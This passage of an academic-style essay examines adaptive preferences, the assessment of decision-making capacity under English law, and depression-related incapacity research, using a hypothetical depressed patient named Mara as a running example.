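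Nussbaum's test depends on what a person wants, regardless of how she came to want it. An adapted preference is a problem only if it is for something that one should not, other things being equal, prefer. An adult who has given up a childhood dream of being the world's best opera singer has adapted, perhaps without noticing, and is no worse off. Nussbaum also discusses educational videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to widen women's sense of their options. She argues that we think the videos improve women's preferences because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. We would not call it progress if equally informative videos had persuaded women to stay hidden at home.

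This seems right about the videos, but the reasoning is circular. Nussbaum hopes to justify her list by a broad consensus among people with reliable preferences, and her test counts a preference as reliable only if it favours what is on the list. The test is also limited to helping a government decide which opportunities to provide. As Begon points out, few capability theorists would force anyone to use them. On this view, Mara's wish to drop physiotherapy is no reason to stop offering it to her, but she need not attend.

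### Five later tests

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) keeps the appeal to flourishing and drops Elster's charge of irrationality. On the definition quoted in a review of the book by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a preference is adaptive when it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
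3. We believe she might give it up if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

Khader is at least as interested in how outsiders misapply the label. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation prefers it. They overlook trade-offs that other people have imposed, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and be physically harmed if she refuses her husband. They also mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a failure to flourish. A helper could make the first mistake with Mara by treating a cancelled appointment as a sign of despair when the clinic is two bus rides away and sitting hurts.

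Khader also claims that people with adaptive preferences do not lack autonomy, partly on the grounds that the opposite view would do harm by encouraging outsiders to tell people to abandon their own values. As the Notre Dame reviewer objects, a conclusion can be unpleasant to act on and still be true. This objection doesn't affect the three conditions, because they don't mention autonomy.

Rosa Terlazzo returns to autonomy as the test. On her account, a preference is autonomous only if it has survived reflection in the presence of genuinely valuable alternatives that the person recognises as open to her. If the person reflects on those alternatives and prefers something worthless, the preference is still autonomous.

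Colburn offers another autonomy test. A preference lacks independence when its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she learned of it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they find out about the frames, they either find their own reason to want it or disown the craving. The character planner easily passes this test, but the fox fails it, because he cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

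Begon distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive preference". A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and would be better off giving it up and getting what she then wanted. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what a just society owes her, however rationally she formed it. Sen's widows may have reasonably put their children's meals ahead of their own, out of love or because well-fed children could later look after them. Their contentment would then be a sensible response to their situation, but still a bad reason to treat the widowers first. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon adds that no single account of adaptive preferences will serve every purpose, since a person can be reliable about her own good but not about her entitlements, or the reverse.

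The sceptics doubt that adaptation matters. Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has failed to show anything wrong with preferences that have hidden explanations. In an earlier defence of adaptive preferences, he proposed asking whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. Dale Dorsey grants that some adaptive preferences lack authority, but argues that this is never because they are adaptive. If he is right, the fact that suffering led someone to adapt does not by itself give a helper a reason to discount the resulting preference.

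### What the tests imply for Mara

Suppose Mara stopped missing climbing because her pain made it impossible, and formed her gloomy view of treatment while depressed. The tests then give roughly the following results.

| Test | Give away the climbing gear (A) | Cancel care and visits, and resign (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Did she adapt without noticing? | Suspect, unless she came to terms with the loss knowingly | Suspect only if losing hope is a way of adapting |
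| Does she want something she should not? | No | Yes, probably |
| Does it conflict with basic flourishing, and might she drop it in better conditions? | No | Yes, if she would drop it once she recovered |
| Does she see valuable alternatives as open to her? | Yes, if she sees other things worth doing | No, if depression hides them |
| Must the explanation stay hidden from her? | No, if she can admit it and still not miss climbing | Perhaps not, if she knows she is depressed |
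| Is it a poor guide to what she is owed? | Yes | Yes |
| Would she endorse it on reflection? | Yes | Yes while depressed, perhaps not otherwise |

Elster's original test most threatens the first request, but for a weak reason. Many people lose interest in a sport after an injury without ever deciding to, and a helper who refused to give away their equipment until they could explain the change would be a nuisance. Begon's justice test gives a surprising but useful answer. Mara's assistant can give away the gear because she wants it gone, but a health insurer could not fairly cite her contentment as a reason to pay for less pain treatment.

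The third request shows the weakness of the autonomy tests. Colburn's test works best on influences that weaken when people notice them, and depression often doesn't. Someone can know that she is depressed, accept that this is why everything looks pointless, and still see everything as pointless. Colburn presents his test as a necessary condition for independence, so passing it does not guarantee that a preference is sound. Bruckner's reflective test depends on the state of mind in which Mara reflects, and today she would probably endorse her request. Terlazzo's test does better. Valuable alternatives exist, since the physiotherapy appointments are in the calendar and the friends are willing to come, but depression may have taken away Mara's ability to see them as alternatives.

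Khader's and Nussbaum's tests provide the strongest case against the third request, but they rely on someone else's view of what is good for Mara. It is fairly safe to assume that company is better for her than isolation, but much less safe to assume that she would be better off keeping her job, since leaving work is sometimes the best thing a person in constant pain can do.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests looking more closely at how a preference forms. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, he describes a seriously ill patient who agrees to a risky operation because her society has taught her, through everything from novels to school lessons, that only a productive life has value. Her consent seems less than fully effective. He contrasts her with Holt, who doesn't want a child but has one under heavy social pressure, and then comes to value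 parenthood by spending time with the child. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective. Both were under unjust pressure, but Holt had close contact with parenthood and room to make up their own mind.

Three years without climbing have shown Mara what her life is like without it, an experience something like Holt's. Her despair about physiotherapy is less grounded in this kind of experience if she formed it over four months in which she could hardly notice any sign of improvement. Pettigrew expressly limits his claim to unjust social pressure, so the extension to depression is not his, though his reasons seem to support it.

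Even a clear result from one of these tests would not settle what Mara's assistant should do. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, from autonomy as non-alienation, living by commitments that are truly one's own. Most tests for adaptive preferences bear on the second. A person can still have the final say over whether to act on a wish that conflicts with everything she cares about, as people with capacity often do. *First among equals*, written with doctors in mind, goes further and argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between normal and adaptive preferences that a clinician could use with a real patient. The exercise with Mara supports this, since half of the entries in the table depend on facts about her thinking that she might not know herself.

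It also gives Dorsey's position some support, because the request that clearly comes from adaptation is the harmless one. If anything is wrong with the other request, the problem seems to be a false belief or a failure to see alternatives, and a helper can ask about those directly.

### The objection from disability

A theory that lets outsiders discount contentment is dangerous for anyone whose contentment outsiders find hard to believe, such as disabled people, given the disability paradox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss their contentment. The approach treats a physical disability as the absence of some basic good, such as bodily health, so a disabled life cannot be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. Someone who prefers her disabled life therefore prefers something worse because better options are closed to her, which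 makes her preference adaptive, and so it doesn't count.

If this reasoning were sound, no favourable report from a disabled person could ever be evidence that disability is compatible with a good life, and the people best placed to correct the opposite conclusion would be unable to do so. Barnes, quoted by Begon, warns that misapplied models of adaptive preference "can simply entrench pre-existing biases".

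Begon accepts much of this criticism of Nussbaum but wants to keep the concept. Without it, she argues, an injustice that nobody complains about might never come to light. She denies that the capability approach must ordinarily exclude disabled people's preferences, or that the label has to be an insult. Almost everyone has some preferences for reasons they cannot see, and where such preferences matter to justice, the fault usually lies in the person's circumstances rather than their ability to reason.

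Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, gives a reply that is more useful in clinical practice. He argues that autonomy-based and well-being-based accounts both rule out blanket claims that disabled people's judgments of their own lives are distorted. On either account, whether a preference is adaptive depends on the particular person and how she came to hold it. A doctor therefore may not assume that a cheerful wheelchair user is fooling herself, nor may an advocate assume that a miserable one has merely absorbed other people's prejudice. Stramondo directs his argument at disability bioethicists as well as mainstream ones, since both groups sometimes make such blanket claims.

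Begon's defence works well for a theorist deciding what a health service should provide. It protects patients less well, because a doctor who hears that a preference is adaptive is likely to take this as permission to discount it for every purpose. Stramondo's requirement of evidence about the individual protects them better.

It is less clear how far this supports trusting Mara when she says that nothing will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists major depression among the paradigm disabilities, but notes that Barnes limits her own case to physical ones. The limit makes sense because depression may affect a person's ability to judge her own life, while losing the use of her legs does not. A helper therefore has some reason to doubt Mara's forecast about treatment, but very little reason to doubt what she says about how much her back hurts or whether she misses climbing.

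### Is giving up a form of adaptation?

Despair resembles sour grapes in that someone comes to think recovery is out of reach and stops wanting the things that lead to it. The resemblance is weaker than it first seems, for two reasons.

The fox's adaptation makes him feel better. Sen worried that when hopeless beggars and dominated housewives take pleasure in small mercies, their cheerfulness hides their deprivation. Despair doesn't make people feel better, and nobody looking at Mara's calendar of cancelled visits would conclude that she is satisfied and needs nothing more. So the error that Elster and Sen wanted to prevent is not the likely one here.

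In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox is right that he can't reach the grapes but wrong about how they taste. A depressed person may instead be wrong about what is possible for her, in which case the error comes before any adaptation. Giving up on a cure that really is impossible can be wise, and for some dying patients it is close to what doctors hope to see. But the word "adaptive" also covers giving up on a cure that is likely to work, which is a mistake about the odds.

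Most of these theories were also built to oppose marginalisation and oppression. Terlazzo requires any account of adaptive preferences to serve that purpose and to leave out preferences unrelated to it. By this standard, a wish that comes purely from illness may fall outside such an account.

### Colburn's paradox

In *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, Colburn (2013) agrees that adaptation is not the main problem with decisions to die. Some people may adapt their wishes to a perceived lack of options, and nobody can check or correct the decision afterwards. But he sees little reason to think that people generally want to die only because they are deceived about their own motives. He thinks a more serious problem is how bad their alternatives are, which they usually understand very well.

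His argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This requires "evaluative responsibility" for how one's life goes, meaning a relation to the results of one's choices that makes it fair to leave one to bear them. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you a choice, but you are not responsible in this sense for your empty purse, and you are entitled to have the money back. Following the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, Colburn says that choices of this kind are non-voluntary. The paradox runs:

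1. A decision is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative.
2. Non-voluntariness undermines her evaluative responsibility for what follows from the decision.
3. Whatever undermines evaluative responsibility undermines autonomy.
4. At present, most people who decide to die do so because they have no acceptable alternative.
5. So, from 1 and 4, most decisions to die are at present non-voluntary.
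6. So, from 2 and 5, most of them undermine the person's evaluative responsibility.
7. So, from 3 and 6, most of them undermine the person's autonomy.

People usually defend assisted dying as a way of respecting autonomy, so the conclusion looks paradoxical. The argument is valid, and its first premise is a definition. To support the fourth premise, Colburn cites surveys and interviews in which people gave reasons such as pain without prospect of relief, dependence on others, and distress for themselves and their families. He assumes that many of these prospects would be unacceptable by almost any reasonable standard.

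A critic can treat the conclusion as absurd and reject the second or third premise. For example, the critic might argue that illness is nobody's doing, so a sick person's lack of options is unlike a robbery victim's. Colburn answers that other people are partly responsible for how painful and disempowering an illness is, since palliative medicine and social care could relieve much of it. He also thinks that the source of a bad set of options doesn't affect whether a choice among them is voluntary.

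His second answer also covers a patient who agrees to an amputation because she would otherwise die. She chooses it because she has no acceptable alternative, so by this definition her choice is non-voluntary. Yet plainly the surgeon may operate if she consents and may not if she refuses. So even if Colburn is right that such choices diminish autonomy, that alone does not deprive them of authority.

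Colburn doesn't want anyone to override these decisions. If the law stops a person from acting on a considered decision, she loses control over how her life ends, which also damages her autonomy. He would rather make the fourth premise false. Someone who joins the army because the alternative is destitution acts non-voluntarily. If the state guarantees everyone a decent income and she still enlists, she must have another reason. Good palliative care, and forms of support that disabled and elderly people help to design, could do the same for decisions about dying, though he concedes that this would never work for everyone. On Colburn's argument, better care strengthens the case for legalising euthanasia, because it makes the remaining requests more likely to be voluntary. Opponents of legalisation often present palliative care as a substitute for it.

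The paradox does not cover people who wrongly believe they have no acceptable alternative. As Colburn states the condition, a choice is non-voluntary only if the alternatives really are unacceptable, and the person's thinking so is not enough. A patient who correctly sees that she faces untreatable pain therefore chooses non-voluntarily, while a depressed patient who wrongly believes that her pain is untreatable does not. The argument casts doubt only on the first patient's decision. A helper needs a separate way to find out whether a person is right about her options.

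### Self-sacrifice and the fear of being a burden

Colburn doubts that the law could reliably detect why someone wants to die. An elderly parent who asks for help to end her life may want to escape pain, feel that her life's work is done, want to spare her children the sight of her suffering, or sense that they would like her out of the way. These motives can look identical from outside, and questioning her closely enough to tell them apart would be intrusive at a terrible time.

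Some of these motives may be more common in women. Khader's chapter in the same collection covers gendered adaptive preferences, and The Conversation's *We need to address questions of gender in assisted dying* notes that women are less likely than men to receive care from a partner or family, and more likely to have to pay for it. The article also suggests that women are arguably more self-sacrificing, whether by nature or upbringing. It cites a study of assisted suicides, mostly of women, in which fear of being a burden was a prominent reason, and a friend of one of the women said "she felt it was a gift to her family". This is weak evidence that gender makes the difference, because a study of mostly women can't show that men in the same position would feel differently.

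Pettigrew gives a lower-stakes example, in which you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because your family always punished you for wanting anything for yourself. He thinks it would be wrong of the visitor to accept, even though the generosity is now genuinely yours. A woman who offers to die to spare her family may be making the same sort of gift. But Khader's warning about imposed trade-offs also applies. If the only care available to her would exhaust her daughter or use up the family's savings, she may have judged her situation correctly, and her preferences may not be self-effacing at all.

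Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, offers a way to proceed without first deciding which it is. Before judging a patient's preference, a clinician should ask how it came to make sense in her circumstances, whether she has realistic alternatives, and, if she has none, what would have to change to give her some. For the woman who fears being a burden, the change might be paid care at home. For Mara it might be treatment for depression, a physiotherapist who visits, or shorter hours at work. Either of them could accept the help and still want what she wanted before, but the helper would then know much more about why.

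## How does the law decide whether a patient's choice must be followed?

English courts mostly ask whether a patient has the capacity to make a decision, not why she made it. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a comment in a Singapore law journal, records a 1992 ruling by Lord Donaldson, then one of the country's most senior judges, that an adult may refuse treatment whether her reasons are "rational or irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Doctors must obey a refusal from a patient with capacity, even if she will die as a result. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides according to her best interests. Mara's doctors could therefore respect her refusal of an operation without first working out whether the refusal is an adaptive preference. They would only need to know whether she can use the information about the operation to make a decision.

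### The test step by step

In England and Wales, the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which presumes that every adult has capacity. Anyone who claims that a patient lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not, and must first have tried all practicable steps to help the patient decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), for example, the judge accepted that a woman's refusal of dialysis could be called unwise, but ruled that the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity.

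An assessor who has real doubts then works through three steps:

1. Identify the decision. Capacity concerns a particular matter at a particular time, so a person can have it for one choice and lack it for another, or lose it and regain it.
2. Ask whether she can make that decision. Under the Act, she cannot if she is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision.
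3. If she cannot, ask whether the reason is an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. Under the Act, this can be temporary.

The order of the last two steps matters because an assessor who started from a diagnosis might assume that a depressed patient cannot decide and then look for evidence of it. The UK Supreme Court put the question about ability first in a 2021 case, *A Local Authority v JB*, according to the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. There must also be a "clear, causative nexus" between the impairment and the inability, a requirement that the Court of Appeal has since enforced, according to Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations*. Lawyers call this a functional approach, as opposed to judging people by their diagnosis or by the wisdom of their choices.

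The bar for each ability is fairly low. A patient who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as understanding it, and she need only remember it long enough to decide. But the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, and of making no choice.

The law would first treat Mara's requests to cancel physiotherapy, cancel her friends' visits and resign as separate decisions, and she might be able to make some of them but not others. She can probably understand what physiotherapy involves, remember it and say what she wants. It is less clear whether someone convinced that nothing will help can use or weigh the information that physiotherapy might help.

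### Two patients who kept the right to refuse

C, a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia, had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. When he developed gangrene in 1993, a surgeon gave him at best a 15% chance of surviving unless he had his leg amputated below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He accepted a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which succeeded. He then asked a court to forbid the hospital from ever amputating without his consent.

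According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided decision-making into three stages: a patient has to comprehend and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. An outside psychiatrist had testified that C did not really believe what doctors told him about his treatment, though the psychiatrist thought C could still decide. The judge found that C believed it "in his own way" and granted the order. The Act does not separately require belief, so a patient's disbelief now seems to matter mainly when it stops her from understanding or weighing the information.

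C's own psychiatrist was sure he lacked capacity. The judge rejected her opinion, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. The judge thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of C's ability to decide.

The second case involved no mental illness. In 2001, a malformed blood vessel in her spinal cord left Ms B, a woman in her early forties, paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off. Two psychiatrists found that she had capacity and then changed their minds, so the hospital called off its preparations. In August another psychiatrist found that she had capacity, but the doctors who had looked after her for months still could not bring themselves to switch off the ventilator. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled in the High Court that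 Ms B had had capacity since August and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

A spinal surgeon objected on grounds similar to the findings of research on adaptation to disability. He knew of patients who, soon after an injury, had wanted to die and were later glad that doctors had ignored them. He therefore thought that Ms B could not give informed consent until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. The judge answered that people often have to choose between treatments without having experienced them. On the surgeon's view, no patient like Ms B could refuse rehabilitation until she had been through it. This is a good answer to the question of who should decide, but it leaves open whether Ms B was right about how she would have felt. The surgeon's evidence on that was also weaker than it sounds, because his study included nobody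 who had gone home still needing a ventilator.

Butler-Sloss warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of her decision, since a choice that shocks them may reflect different values. Even a court can find the two hard to separate. *Comment on Re B (Adult: Refusal of Medical Treatment)* points out that Butler-Sloss examined Ms B's reasons in detail before finding her competent, although earlier judges had said that a competent patient needs no reasons. These positions are compatible if the court treats reasons only as evidence of how the patient thinks. In practice, though, a patient who explains herself as well as Ms B did will more easily be found competent than one who refuses without explanation.

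### Two patients who lacked capacity

Doctors cannot ignore what a patient wants just because the patient lacks capacity. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the Court of Protection considered the case of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing psychotic illness and a badly infected foot. He would probably die within days without an amputation, but might live for about three years with one. Mr B thought his leg would recover if the staff cared for it properly and let him use it, and he shut down any discussion of the options. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that he lacked capacity but refused to authorise the operation against his will.

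The hospital argued that the wishes of someone without capacity should in principle count for less. The judge agreed only that such wishes do not settle the matter automatically. He saw no theoretical limit to how much weight they can carry, and wrote that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. He gave Mr B's wishes great weight. Mr B had opposed amputation for about a year and fiercely valued his independence. The operation would have meant sedating him by force and probably moving him to a nursing home, which he did not want. In Groll's terms, Mr B's will was substantially decisive, as Carl's was when he refused the feeding tube.

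Earlier that year the same court had reached the opposite decision about a woman known as AB, who also needed an amputation to survive. She was severely depressed, had delusions about the staff, and falsely believed she could treat the wound herself. She could not understand the danger she was in. IBTimes UK reported that the judge, Mr Justice Keehan, was concerned "to say the least" about operating against a patient's express wishes, but he allowed the amputation.

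One reason for following Mr B's wishes would be much weaker in Mara's case. The judge thought that Mr B's illness and religious beliefs had been part of him for so long that it made no sense to imagine him without them. Mara has been depressed for four months, and the people around her remember what she was like before. If she lacked capacity to decide about physiotherapy, her refusal would still count, but nobody could say that her hopelessness was an inseparable part of her.

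### The four abilities and the MacCAT-T

Much of the research on capacity uses a model developed by the American psychologist Thomas Grisso and psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. Its four abilities are close to the Act's, but it divides "use or weigh" into appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation means seeing that information about an illness or treatment applies to oneself, and reasoning means comparing the options logically.

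| Mental Capacity Act | Grisso and Appelbaum | What an assessor might look for in Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Understanding | She can explain what physiotherapy involves and what may happen without it |
| Retain | No separate ability | She remembers the explanation for long enough to decide |
| Use or weigh | Appreciation | She accepts that it could help her, and not only other people |
| Use or weigh | Reasoning | She can compare the effort with the possible benefit |
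| Communicate | Expressing a choice | She can say what she has decided |

Grisso and Appelbaum turned the model into an interview called the MacCAT-T, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer describes the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks her to explain them in her own words, then asks what she thinks about them and how she is choosing. Answers earn up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. *The assessment of decision-making competence in patients with depression* pooled three studies and found that depressed patients' average scores, in the same order, were 5.12, 3.87, 6.03 and 1.80, so most did well.

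Appreciation is the hardest of the four to score. The interviewer asks whether the patient thinks the treatment might benefit her. Either answer can earn full marks, because the score depends on whether her explanation rests on a delusion or a serious distortion of reality. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, trace this question to American court rulings from a time when the right to refuse antipsychotic drugs was a major legal issue. They suspect that it works better for schizophrenia than for depression. The scoring rules do allow a zero when severe depression strongly influences a patient's failure to see any possible benefit. So Mara could score zero for saying that nothing will help, but only if the interviewer judged that her depression was severe and strongly influenced her answer.

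The interview also has no pass mark, so a researcher or clinician has to decide how low a score is too low. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of 215 inpatients in which 1.86% lacked capacity by a very lenient cutoff on the interview, while 34.9% lacked it by the criteria in Irish law.

### How often does depression take away capacity?

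The reviews by Hindmarch and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues cover most of the research on depression. The main results on treatment decisions are below. Several of the patients studied were considering electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), a treatment for severe depression that induces a brief seizure under anaesthetic.

| Study | Patients | Impaired or lacking capacity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
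| Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995 | 92 inpatients with major depression | 23.9% impaired in at least one of three abilities | Scores on an earlier version of the interview |
| Bean, 1994 and 1996 | 96 inpatients referred for ECT, most with major depression | 21.9% | Doctors' own judgement |
| Vollmann, 2003 | 35 inpatients | 2.9% to 20%, depending on the cutoff | MacCAT-T scores |
| Cairns, 2005 | 25 inpatients | 16% | MacCAT-T and a draft of the English legal test |
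| Owen, 2008 | 67 inpatients | 31% | MacCAT-T and clinical judgement |
| Maxmin, 2009 | Older inpatients | 9.1% | MacCAT-T and clinical judgement |

(The table in Hindmarch and colleagues' review gives the Vollmann study the same percentages as Grisso and Appelbaum's. This must be a mistake, since five patients out of 35 is not 5.4%. The range above comes from the text of the review.)

Owen's 31% is the highest of these rates, and because the study had only 67 patients, the true figure could plausibly be from 20% to 44%. Even so, most depressed people ill enough to be in hospital could make their own treatment decisions. A rule that removed authority from every depressed patient would wrongly override at least two in three of them, but assuming that depression never affects the ability to decide would be wrong for up to a third.

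In Owen's research, severity of depressed mood was strongly linked to incapacity. This fits the before-and-after studies of treatment preferences, in which the most hopeless patients were the most likely to change their minds. Patients with schizophrenia who recognise that they are ill usually have capacity, but in depression this recognition is a poor guide to capacity. Mara's doctors therefore shouldn't be very reassured about her capacity if she says she knows she is depressed.

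Depressed patients are also more likely to regain capacity. After a month of hospital treatment, their odds of doing so were 5.35 times those of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.47 to 9.55) because there were only 16 depressed patients. It still suggests that waiting is often worthwhile when a depressed patient lacks capacity and the decision can be delayed.

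Marcó-García and colleagues reviewed later research on psychiatric inpatients with any diagnosis. Their meta-analysis compared the symptoms of patients who had capacity with those of patients who lacked it. Those with capacity had milder symptoms (a difference of 0.84 standard deviations), functioned better in daily life (0.90) and did better on a brief cognitive test (0.93), although the last result depended on a single study. Depression and anxiety symptoms were associated with better capacity, which is less surprising given that the other patients mostly had psychosis or mania. The meta-analysis did not estimate an overall rate of incapacity, and the rates in individual studies varied widely with the decision, the patients and the method.

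The review also found that two assessors usually agree about the same patient, though both could be wrong. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the interview misses some impairment in depression, because severely depressed patients awaiting ECT scored well on appreciation in one study, while doctors in another judged about a fifth of similar patients incapable. But those doctors may have been too quick to find incapacity.

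None of these studies included people like Mara, who live at home with chronic pain and depression. The closest study tested 26 women treated as outpatients for major depression, and most did well on a version of the interview that asks about taking part in research. A doctor assessing Mara should therefore expect her to have capacity to refuse physiotherapy, and look carefully for signs that she doesn't.

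### Should riskier choices require more ability?

In the 1992 case, Lord Donaldson also said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Bioethicists call this a sliding scale. James Drane proposed one in the 1980s, with a lenient standard for accepting safe and effective treatment and the strictest standard for refusing it when the patient's life is at stake. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others*. They thought any standard has to balance the risk of overriding people who can decide for themselves against the risk of failing to protect people who can't. In their view, the second mistake becomes worse as the stakes rise.

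On this view, a patient could be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair find this hard to believe, because the patient has the same information to understand and weigh whichever way she decides. The Act's wording seems to support the critics, since it defines the relevant information as including the consequences of deciding "one way or another". A grave decision may still require more ability under the Act, but only because it usually involves more to think about.

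There is also a practical worry. If the required ability depends on how dangerous a choice is, then the doctor's opinion of the choice becomes part of the test, which is close to what Butler-Sloss warned against. The 1992 case itself is an example. A woman of normal intelligence, with no mental illness, had signed a refusal of a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully give her the transfusion. *The Right to Choose* calls the decision morally justifiable but argues that, in a borderline case, the court favoured paternalism over autonomy. (There was also some doubt whether anyone had told her that she might die without the blood.)

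Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, suggest that what should rise with the risk is the evidence of capacity we ask for, and not the ability itself. A simple model shows what this would mean. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has capacity, $H$ the harm of following a choice she was unable to make, and $W$ the wrong of overriding one she was able to make. Following her choice is then better when

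$$p > \frac{H}{H + W}$$

If wrongly following the patient's choice is as bad as wrongly overriding it, a helper should follow it whenever the patient probably has capacity. If wrongly following it would be nine times as bad, the helper needs to be 90% sure that the patient has capacity.

The model is tidier than the original sliding scale, but it conflicts with the Act. Under the Act, a patient with a 70% chance of having capacity keeps the right to decide, however much is at stake, because nobody has shown that she probably lacks capacity. Under the model, she would lose that right whenever $H$ is more than about 2.3 times $W$. A court can still insist on a more careful assessment when a life is at stake, as the psychiatrist whose evidence the judge accepted in Ms B's case recommended. This seems the most defensible part of the idea, because a more careful assessment can show that a patient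 has capacity just as easily as that she lacks it.

### Do capacity tests discriminate?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning the same standing to make legally recognised decisions. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that functional tests like the Act's violate this article and that states should replace them with support.

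Suppose Mara and her neighbour both refuse physiotherapy without properly weighing what it could do for them, Mara because of depression and the neighbour because he is stubborn. Under the third step of the test, only Mara can lose the right to decide. Someone might therefore think that the law lets people without an impairment make careless choices but holds everyone else to a higher standard, even though the test is supposed to depend only on function.

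Removing the third step would make the law more equal, but only by allowing courts to override stubborn people too. Removing the whole test would mean following every refusal, including AB's, whatever the patient believed about her wound. Some patients are unconscious or delirious, and support won't enable them to decide in time. Hindmarch and colleagues think approaches that avoid assessing capacity are unsatisfactory, because doctors still have to respond when a depressed patient chooses something harmful or changes her mind about a serious treatment.

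These replies show that someone must sometimes decide for another person, but not that the decision should depend on what the decider thinks is best. In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggested a presumption that the wishes of a person without capacity determine her best interests unless there is good reason to depart from them. This would have moved the law part of the way towards the convention. In Mr B's case, Peter Jackson rejected the idea, predicting that lawyers would simply argue about what counts as a good reason. He may be right, but the presumption would at least make anyone who wants to override a patient explain why. He nonetheless gave Mr B's wishes significant weight (Series, 2016, *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*), which shows that a judge can reach a similar result without the presumption, though another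 judge might not.

### Helping people decide for themselves

Supported decision-making is a middle course in which the patient makes the decision with other people's help. Spain has gone furthest in this direction among the countries that Marcó-García and colleagues discuss. Its courts now order support where they used to declare people incapable, and supporters may not replace the person's will with their own. England and Wales still test capacity, but assessors must offer practicable help before they can find that someone lacks it.

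Some evidence suggests that simple help works. In one study, about 25% of psychiatric patients could not express a choice between two medications and no treatment, and this rose to 37.5% when researchers gave them more information. Wang and colleagues describe a study of 40 severely depressed patients considering ECT, whose MacCAT-T scores improved after staff taught them about the treatment. The improvement was modest, partly because most had already scored well.

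For Mara, support might mean asking her about physiotherapy at the time of day when her pain is mildest, with a friend present, and separately from the question of her job. Her physiotherapist could show her a record of what she could do before and after the first months of treatment. A two-month trial, with a date for deciding again, would be easier to think about than appointments with no end date.

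Support is more troubling when the decision is about dying. A bill before Parliament in September 2026 would allow some terminally ill adults to get help to end their lives, and it uses the Act's test. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) points out that professionals would then have a legal duty to help a patient become able to make that decision. The post raises the worry that this help could become encouragement to go ahead.

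Support also helps with some of the four abilities more than others. Clear explanations, reminders and patience can make up for poor concentration or a bad memory. They may do much less for someone who understands and remembers the information but cannot believe that it applies to her. If Mara looks through the record of her progress and says that it makes no difference, her physiotherapist will have met the duty to help her decide but may be no closer to knowing whether she is able to decide.

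## Can someone understand a decision and still be ruled by illness?

Mara's physiotherapist faces a problem that psychiatrists have argued about at length in anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people severely restrict what they eat and often intensely fear gaining weight. Many patients can explain that they might die without treatment but still refuse it. If illness has changed what they care about, rather than what they understand, a test of how they handle information could easily miss that change.

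### Patients who did well on the test

In the mid-2000s, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, the medical ethicist Tony Hope and their colleagues interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. The patients did well on the MacCAT-T capacity interview, even though they described changes in their values and in their sense of who they were. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, points out that their good results were unusual, because in studies of depression, schizophrenia and dementia, more patients had counted as impaired on the interview than in their doctors' own judgement.

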